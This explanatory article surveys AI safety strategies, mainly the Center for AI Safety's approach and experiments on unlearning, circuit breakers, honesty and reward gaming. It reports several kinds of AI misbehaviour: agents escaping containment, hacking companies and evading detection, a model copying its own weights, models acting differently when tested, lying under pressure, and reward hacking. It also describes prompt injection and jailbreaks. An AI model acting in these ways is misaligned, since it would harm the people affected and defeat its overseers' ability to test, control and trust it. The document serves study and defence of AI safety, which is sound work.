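# How to develop advanced AI safely: the main strategies and the organisations behind them

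## What safe development means and who works on it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse a system or because the system behaves in ways nobody intended. In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility that machines might escape human control. Such concerns became more pressing once companies began to build general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. The companies that train the most capable of these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

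Many organisations say they have a way to develop such models safely, but their approaches conflict. Some do technical research and try not to make AI more powerful in the process. Some build frontier models themselves, arguing that careful companies should be at the front. Others want outside inspection, deterrence between states, designs with safety guarantees, slower development, or a halt.

### How a frontier model is built

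The *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, is the fullest public account of how developers build advanced AI and of the evidence on its risks. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers ("weights"), and change the weights bit by bit until the program reproduces the patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly, or by using software to check answers to mathematics and coding problems and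 rewarding the correct ones. They then build the model into a product, often with tools that let it work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision. The last two stages are release and monitoring.

No one writes the model's behaviour line by line. Developers cannot fully predict what training will produce, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. This is a large part of why safety requires research as well as careful engineering.

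Developers can do safety work at each stage. They can remove dangerous material from the data. During post-training, they can attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks. Before release, they can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and hire "red teams" to look for ways to make it misbehave. They can also release the model in steps. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. Companies also use models internally, sometimes before releasing them, and outsiders know little about that use.

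### The main terms

*General capabilities* are a model's broad ability across many tasks, as opposed to any property that makes it safer. For example, improving a model's programming skill makes it better at writing both useful and malicious software.

*Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to start a car without its key. The user asks how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires to touch together in another, and neither question looks criminal by itself.

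*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It can fail without any ill will. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the training could not distinguish between them. The reward itself can also be wrong. In another experiment, training AI systems with human feedback made them better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

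*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. One example would be an agent that copied itself to rented servers and kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. A small part of this has happened in a laboratory, where a model copied to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights.

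*Recursive self-improvement* is the process of AI systems building better AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. Suppose a model designs and runs the experiments behind its successor, and the successor can do the same work in half the time. The third generation then arrives sooner than the second did. Safety tests that need a fixed number of weeks take up a growing share of each cycle, so developers become more tempted to cut them.

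That temptation is an instance of a *collective action problem*, in which each party would gain if all held back, but would lose by holding back alone. Every developer might prefer that all of them test their models for three more months, but a company that does so alone risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure between countries, which may avoid safety measures that slow their own industry if they think other countries are not adopting them.

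### Four areas of work, and why they overlap

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of AI scientists that led to the first Singapore Consensus, a shared list of technical research priorities in three areas: risk assessment, development, and control after deployment. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which added societal resilience as a fourth area.

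Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, so that developers and regulators can decide whether to go ahead. One of its tools is the uplift study. Researchers give one group of people access to a model and another group no access, set both the same task, such as planning a biological attack, and compare how far they get.

Development covers methods that make the model itself safer. Filtering the training data is one of the more promising methods. In one study that Casper and Mindermann cite, researchers removed text about biological hazards before pre-training. When they later tried to teach the model that material, the model was more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pre-training.

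Control means watching a system once it is running and stepping in when something goes wrong. Developers can filter what goes in and out, read the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer, or confine an agent to a "sandbox" with no internet access. Societal resilience means preparing for the harm that will still get through. It includes fixing software flaws faster, screening commercial DNA orders and sharing incident reports. Casper and Mindermann say resilience was added because misuse and malfunctions had grown enough to show that prevention alone was insufficient.

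The four areas fit together through *defence in depth*, the practice of stacking several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops an infectious disease alone. Stacking helps more when the safeguards fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, about one attack in a hundred gets past both. If the same attacks get past both, one in ten still succeeds.

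The two questions about the car, for example, can pass both the model's trained refusals and the filter on its inputs, because both layers respond to what the user is typing and each question looks innocent. A monitor that follows an account across conversations has different information and a better chance of detecting misuse, although some misuse is hard to detect even then. The layers may also be becoming less independent. Frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. An AI monitor could therefore miss the same problems as the model it watches.

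More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 list, all as individuals. They include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human level at any mental work). The contributors share common ground on what to study, but not on whether anyone should be building frontier models in the meantime, a policy question which the list does not cover.

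### The state of the evidence

The evidence on risks is strongest for cyberattacks and for harms that are already common, such as fraud and fake sexual images. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. But their review covers only work published before December 2025. By July 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These discoveries help whoever acts on them first, so the figure alone does not show that attackers have gained more than defenders.

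The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, though the tests did not show that they would. It is also hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders people who try to make them.

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 could not cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. But they also noted that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this limitation was unlikely to last long. In July 2026 OpenAI's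 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. That September, Bengio said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had tried to evade detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). These incidents show that some of the relevant behaviour has now occurred outside experiments designed to provoke it, though they fall short of full loss of control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

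Safeguards are improving but still fail often. One common attack hides instructions in a web page or e-mail to hijack the AI agent that reads it. Developers report that, for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the success rate of such attacks fell but was still relatively high after ten attempts. A public contest collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer says it will apply. There is little evidence yet on how well these frameworks work.

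Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and can behave differently in each. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was a few years ago, and this affects every strategy that relies on testing.

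Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and his colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. A United Nations scientific panel made much the same point in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people are involved in several of these efforts. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the Singapore steering committee and is affiliated with LawZero, a nonprofit with its own safety strategy. Casper and Mindermann also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. However, nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed that report, as did staff of the main developers,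 and its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of predictions of AI catastrophe.

### Who does the work

Four kinds of organisation matter most in AI safety. Nonprofits such as the US-based Center for AI Safety do research and try to influence policy. Frontier developers such as Anthropic study the safety of the models they sell. Government institutes give states some technical expertise of their own. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models on the separate steps an AI system would need to perform to copy itself. It found them good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at the other steps. Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research examine other organisations' models.

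A developer knows what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, but it often publishes only part of this. Everyone else depends to some degree on what developers choose to share or must disclose by law.

Four questions make it possible to compare strategies as different as a laboratory method and an international ban:

- How is the strategy supposed to reduce risk? A plausible answer names the harm and the steps by which the strategy would prevent it.
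- What evidence supports it? This can range from experiments on current models to analogies with nuclear weapons.
- Who pays for it? Money from customers, donors and governments comes with different pressures.
- Why do its holders prefer it to ordinary commercial development, in which a company builds what customers will buy and deals with problems as they appear?

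## The Center for AI Safety's rule against raising capabilities

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that does research, supports other researchers and argues for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, its director, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. CAIS became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building advanced AI. The statement proposed no remedy, which probably made it easier for people with conflicting strategies to sign.

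CAIS does not fund itself by selling AI models. Hendrycks wrote two of the papers behind its approach with fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. CAIS supports other researchers mainly by lending them computing power, because many outside industry cannot afford the chips that advanced safety experiments need. Its computing cluster began with 256 A100 chips, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, while the newer *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists 80. The cluster is free to use, but only for safety projects that CAIS has approved in advance, under the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*. It is far too small to train a frontier model, so it suits experiments on existing models.

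### The rule and the reasoning behind it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) states in *AI Safety Research* that it does no research that would make a model safer by making it more capable in general. For example, it would not try to reduce a model's wrong answers by increasing its knowledge. The rule allows CAIS to measure capability and to experiment on capable models that other people have built.

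The aim is *differential safety progress*, meaning research that improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) compare two researchers who raise a model's score on a safety test by the same amount. One leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, while the other makes the model more intelligent across the board. The second researcher has also produced a more powerful system, so the effect on overall safety is harder to judge. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra power a "capabilities externality", after the economic term for a side effect that falls on others.

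They first argue that greater capability can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an example from drug research. In 2022 scientists took an AI system for designing non-toxic medicines and changed its reward to favour toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them new.

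The argument also holds that companies will keep improving capabilities whether or not safety researchers help, because customers pay for them, but that companies have weaker reasons to guard against rare disasters. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (ML is machine learning), point to Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators may not fill the gap in time, since they almost always write strong safety rules only after a catastrophe.

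Safety effort is scarce. Safety researchers add little by making models more accurate, since industry would have done that anyway, but they may contribute something nobody else would by working on a neglected problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that safety research should improve safety beyond what would have happened by default.

The claim about neglect is less accurate than it was in 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that many companies had no safety research team. The leading frontier developers now all do safety research, so CAIS has to keep checking which problems they still neglect.

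### What CAIS wants researchers to work on

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came out before CAIS existed, but CAIS still refers people to it for suitable topics if they want to use its cluster. The paper divides the field into four problems.

Robustness means coping with unusual events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car must recognise a tilted stop sign, but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest simulating many such rare events to find out where models fail.

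Monitoring means spotting dangers that arise while a system is running or that are hidden inside a model. An attacker could, for instance, train a face-recognition system to admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. In one proposed contest, some researchers would plant hidden behaviours like this and others would try to find them.

In this paper, alignment includes both choosing a system's goals and making the system pursue them. One agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Developers often train agents with a second model that scores the agents' behaviour, so it is useful to search that model for loopholes before an agent finds them.

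Systemic safety concerns the surroundings in which people use AI. One task is to train models that detect intruders and repair insecure software, which makes it harder for attackers to steal or take over an AI system.

Work on software security does not fit the rule well, because a model that repairs code well must program well, and programming is a general capability. The paper also recommends building systems that reason about values as well as an expert philosopher, which would take strong general reasoning. A strict reading of the rwould remove both from the agenda. The security work is also no longer neglected. In 2021 there was very little research on applying AI to cybersecurity. By July 2026, as described in the previous section, new models had multiplied the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software.

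*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* starts from the harms instead and sorts them by cause:

| Source of risk | What goes wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI on purpose to cause mass harm, for example with an engineered virus | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
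| Organisational risks | A developer has an accident, leaks a model or suppresses internal warnings | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | AI systems pursue flawed goals, seek power or deceive the people overseeing them | Research on how to keep AI systems controllable |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe rogue AI as a more technical problem than the other three risks. Most remedies for the others need laws, treaties or better management, which a rule about what to research can do little to bring about. CAIS also works on policy, including a proposal for deterrence between states.

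### How the Safetywashing study measured capability

To apply the rule, a researcher needs a way to tell whether a safety gain is really a capability gain. Ren, Basart and colleagues propose one in *Safetywashing* (2024), their word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Most of the researchers worked at CAIS and Hendrycks supplied the idea, so CAIS was testing an assumption of its own strategy. However, the team published its code, which lets others check the work.

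The team took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. Because the tests use different scales, they first adjusted each set of scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. If *B* is a model's adjusted score on a test and *w* is the weight of that test, then

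capability score = *w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*₁₂,

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The actual scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 sets of results, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest.

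Ren and colleagues then asked whether each safety benchmark put the models in the same order as the capability score. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability. If a safety test also ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, every difference is zero and the correlation is 1. If it ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 10, and the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. Knowing which model is more capable then gives no help in guessing which is safer. A test that ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1 has a correlation of −1, and the most capable model is the least safe.

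These figures are correlations written as percentages, so 100% means a correlation of 1. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They also compared safety scores with the computing used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the models. The results were mostly similar, so a developer could improve many safety scores simply by training a larger model.

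### Which safety tests tracked capability

Ren and colleagues counted around half of the safety benchmarks as largely measuring capability. The table shows some of their results for chat models, scored so that a higher number always means a safer model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
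|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Solving language problems chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
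| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks generated by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
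| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

On the ethics tests, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. For example, researchers had given similar arguments for treating both resistance to older text attacks and resistance to jailbreaks as separate from general ability, but only the jailbreak tests turned out to be separate.

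The strongly negative result for WMDP is almost guaranteed by its scoring. WMDP tests knowledge but inverts the score, so a model that knows more scores lower. It is still hard to use for safetywashing, because making a model smarter doesn't raise its score.

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is the clearest example of how a safety measure can turn into a capability measure. One common metric, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a refinement term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Lower scores are better. A model with a constant stated confidence of 60% that is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model with a constant stated confidence of 99% that is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of about 0.01 and a refinement term of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a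 total of about 0.10. The second model gets the better score even though it is overconfident. Across chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 20.1% for a metric that keeps only the calibration error.

### How much the study can show

A high correlation across models does not show that a safety method is useless. The study compares different models, while a safety researcher usually changes one model and looks for an improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which they say may isolate calibration when a researcher compares techniques on a single model. GPQA is a similar case, because its makers meant it for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. The model's own score measures capability, but the study did not measure how much a particular method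 of supervision helps a person.

CAIS responds that good practice of this kind does not last. Ren and colleagues give the example of image recognition, where researchers first proposed tests that corrected for general accuracy, but later work drifted away from them. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety result. The BBQ paper had presented that part as a comparison exercise, and it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues prefer to design tests that cannot reward capability in the first place. CAIS followed this advice in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

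The low correlations deserve less confidence than the high ones. Two unrelated rankings of 26 models would show a correlation beyond 39% in either direction about one time in twenty. The correlations for bias and for the two jailbreak tests in the table are all between −39% and 39%. The models were also not independent, since eight of the 26 came from the Qwen family. Some results also depended on the stage of training. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was −37.3% for chat models but 30.8% for base models, which have only been pre-trained. For human-written jailbreaks, it was −31.4% for chat models and −79.2% for base models.

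All the models in the main analysis were downloadable and dated from 2024 or earlier. Post-training has changed a lot since then, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, though the strongest correlations were large enough that small changes would not overturn them. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change, and their method is still usable.

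The study's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion about alignment. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, partly because scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena correlated so closely with capability. But both tests measure how much people, or an AI judge standing in for them, like a model's answers. A model could score well on both and still cheat or deceive when nobody was checking. The correlation is good evidence that these are poor tests of alignment, but much weaker evidence about whether alignment research is worthwhile.

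### Safety work that needs more capable systems

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers don't need to build more capable models, even though some safety problems appear only in such models. They say researchers can study the many other important problems, let the rest of the field raise capabilities, and then use the results. CAIS's cluster makes this more practical. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject an argument close to Anthropic's case for building frontier models, that a team with good motives should race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

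The hardest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that rewards answers people like. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that RLHF can make models more generally intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, defends the work. According to the essay, most machine-learning researchers before 2017 thought that training with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it. It argues that someone had to make the simple version work before others would study its faults, and that more sophisticated methods depended on the same kind of feedback.

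This defence has some merit. Without a working form of such training, researchers could not have run the experiment mentioned in the previous section, which found that the training made models more convincing but no more correct. But the technique also made models more useful and easier to sell. If companies would soon have developed it anyway, safety researchers gained little by doing it first. The longer companies would have taken, the more the early work helped safety research, but the more it also advanced capabilities. It is therefore hard to claim the safety benefit without accepting responsibility for the gain in capabilities.

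Hendrycks and Mazeika say researchers should improve the balance between safety and capabilities. They also offer a stricter standard for those who want to be more cautious, which is to avoid raising capabilities at all. Suppose one project improves safety by 2 units and leaves capabilities unchanged, while another improves safety by 8 units and capabilities by 1. Only the first project meets the stricter standard, even though the second is better unless that one unit of capability does more than 6 units' worth of harm, and nobody has a reliable way to measure such units.

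The case for strictness is therefore mainly practical. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays that makes "minimal capabilities externalities" one of its three pillars, argues that safety research which advances capabilities cannot safely spread to a large research community. A single careful team might judge correctly that an exception is worthwhile, but thousands of researchers with careers and funding at stake would probably make too many exceptions. This is a reasonable argument for strictness as a default, but a weak one against a particular project with a large and well-measured safety benefit.

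### CAIS's own capability benchmarks

CAIS tries not to raise AI capabilities, but it also publishes tests that measure them. Its list of research labels three papers "Capability Benchmark": *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many fields; *EnigmaEval*, a set of long puzzles; and the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how much remote work AI can automate. According to CAIS's *Field Building*, the exam is meant to help people evaluate what AI systems can do in the years ahead.

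These tests do not strictly break the rule, since CAIS does not present a higher score on them as a safety gain. They are also useful, because governments and researchers need to know how capable models are before deciding which safeguards to require. Ren and colleagues list providing this kind of information as one of the two main purposes of a benchmark.

The other purpose they list is less comfortable for CAIS, because they describe a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers that shapes where research effort and money go. *Humanity's Last Exam* has become part of that competition. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues published the benchmark in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Models improved on many other tests over the same period, so the exam may have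 done very little to speed up progress. But CAIS asks other researchers to measure whether their work advances capabilities as a side effect, and its own benchmarks are a natural place to apply that standard.

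## The Center for AI Safety's experiments on knowledge, honesty and cheating

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at CAIS and partner institutions developed several ways to make a model safer by changing its internal activity. From 2025 they focused more on measuring behaviour, including whether models lie under pressure and whether AI agents cheat on their work. Most of this work follows the rule against raising general capabilities, but the strength of the evidence varies a good deal between papers.

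### Finding a concept inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed studying each list as a whole instead of tracing individual neurons and their connections. They looked for a direction in the activations that tracks a concept such as honesty.

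To find one, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed mainly in that concept, such as the same instruction with a request to answer honestly or dishonestly. They recorded the activations for both, subtracted one set from the other, and applied principal component analysis to the differences. (CAIS later used the same method to compute its capability score.) The main direction of difference is the "reading vector", *v*. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. If *R* is the list of activations for a new text, then

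concept score = *R* · *v* = *R*₁*v*₁ + *R*₂*v*₂ + …

Suppose a model has only two activations, *R* = (2, 1), and the concept's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Researchers can strengthen the concept by adding a multiple of *v*. Adding 2*v* gives (3.2, 2.6), which scores 4. They can also remove the concept by subtracting the part of *R* that lies along *v*, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 0. Shifting the activations provides better evidence than reading them, because a score that rises when a model lies shows only a correlation. If the model lies less after a shift, the direction plays some part in causing the behaviour.

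The main reading result came from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, on which three LLaMA-2 chat models chose the right answer 32.3% of the time on average. When Zou and colleagues used the truthfulness direction to pick the answer instead, accuracy rose to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find that direction. They concluded that the models often knew the right answer but gave another, which they called dishonesty. They define an *honest* model as one that says what it believes, and a *truthful* model as one that avoids saying false things.

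That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. The largest model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to 59.2% when it was asked to rate in words how truthful each answer was, without any access to its activations, so much of the gap came from how the test was scored. CAIS's Safetywashing study later found that TruthfulQA scores mostly track capability. That is less of a problem here, because the improvement came from the same models with no further training. Other researchers also took up the approach, and a survey of it, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, appeared in 2025.

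### Removing dangerous knowledge

The usual protection against misuse is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge if someone gets past the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the knowledge itself, which is known as unlearning. They first built a benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing anything dangerous. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover topics close to hazardous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive.

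The first version of their unlearning method, CUT, builds on representation engineering. It finds a direction *h* by subtracting the model's activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. It then adjusts the model's weights to make two quantities small. If *M* gives the activations of the model in training and *M*₀ those of the original, then

forget loss = average of ‖*M*(*x*) − (*M*₀(*x*) + *c* *h*)‖² over hazardous texts *x*,

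retain loss = average of ‖*M*(*y*) − *M*₀(*y*)‖² over harmless texts *y*,

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss.

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list of numbers, so the retain loss is zero when the activations on harmless text have not changed. The number *c* sets how hard to push, and *α* sets how much weight to give the retain loss. The later version, RMU, drops the novice direction and instead pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction *r*, which scrambles the model's processing of that text. Its forget loss therefore measures the distance between *M*(*x*) and *c* *r*.

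The results below are for CUT. Guessing would score 25% on every test, and MMLU is a test of general academic knowledge.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

The models' accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, and their general knowledge declined modestly. Li and colleagues also tested the models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was similar to that on the public questions, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

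But the method also sharply lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security, subjects that doctors and security staff need to know. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved professionals the original. They did not try unlearning in chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss.

### Interrupting harmful answers

Circuit breakers apply a similar idea to harmful answers of any kind. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to redirect their internal activations when they begin to produce harmful text. In theory this works whatever the prompt, so developers don't have to anticipate each attack. Several of the researchers worked at Gray Swan AI, some of them in addition to CAIS.

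The rerouting loss compares the new model's activations on harmful text with the original model's:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*M*₀(*x*), *M*(*x*))).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the activations away from the pattern that produced the harmful answer until they are at right angles to it. A retain loss again keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. At the start of training, only the rerouting loss counts, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

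The team then tried to make the models comply with harmful requests under ten conditions, ranging from no attack to very strong attacks. Circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. A version of Mistral trained against specific attacks had a rate of 31.7%. That version also became noticeably worse at conversation, while the circuit-breaker models stayed almost as good as before.

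These defences have made misuse harder but not impossible. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) concluded that the original claims for circuit breakers may be overstated.

### Honesty under pressure

*Representation Engineering* includes a conversation in which a model plays a student who got a D− and has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook. The model answers truthfully when asked what grade it received, but after being told that it needs to avoid a bad grade, it answers B+ and adds that this is a lie.

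The MASK benchmark, which CAIS researchers and others published in March 2025, tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It first asks the model about a fact in a neutral setting and treats the answer as the model's belief. It then gives the model a reason to say something else. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief.

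In an invented example, the model is asked in the neutral setting whether people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye, which they can't. In the pressured setting, it works for a tour company that advertises the Wall as visible from the Moon and loses bookings when staff say otherwise. A customer asks whether the advertisement is true.

| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
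|---|---|---|---|
| Not visible | Not visible | Yes | Yes |
| Not visible | Visible | Yes | No |
| Visible | Visible | No | Yes |
| Visible | Not visible | No | No |

The model in the third row would lose marks on a normal test of factual accuracy, although it told the customer what it believed. The model in the second row would pass if the test included only the neutral question.

The Center for AI Safety reports that most frontier models did well on existing tests of truthfulness but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Representation engineering improved their honesty. Work on honesty fits CAIS's rule well because, as mentioned earlier, larger models were no more honest.

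The method assumes that the neutral answer is a good guide to what the model believes. A model that gave the same false answer in both settings would count as honest but mistaken, even if it had deliberately misled the tester twice. It is also not always clear what counts as a lie when the instructions ask a model to play a part. The tour company's customer would be misled even if the model was playing a part, but a user who asked for a story about a dishonest student would not.

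### Cheating when honest work fails

Reward gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. OpenAI named it as a contributing factor in the attack on Hugging Face. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward gaming that CAIS released in September 2026.

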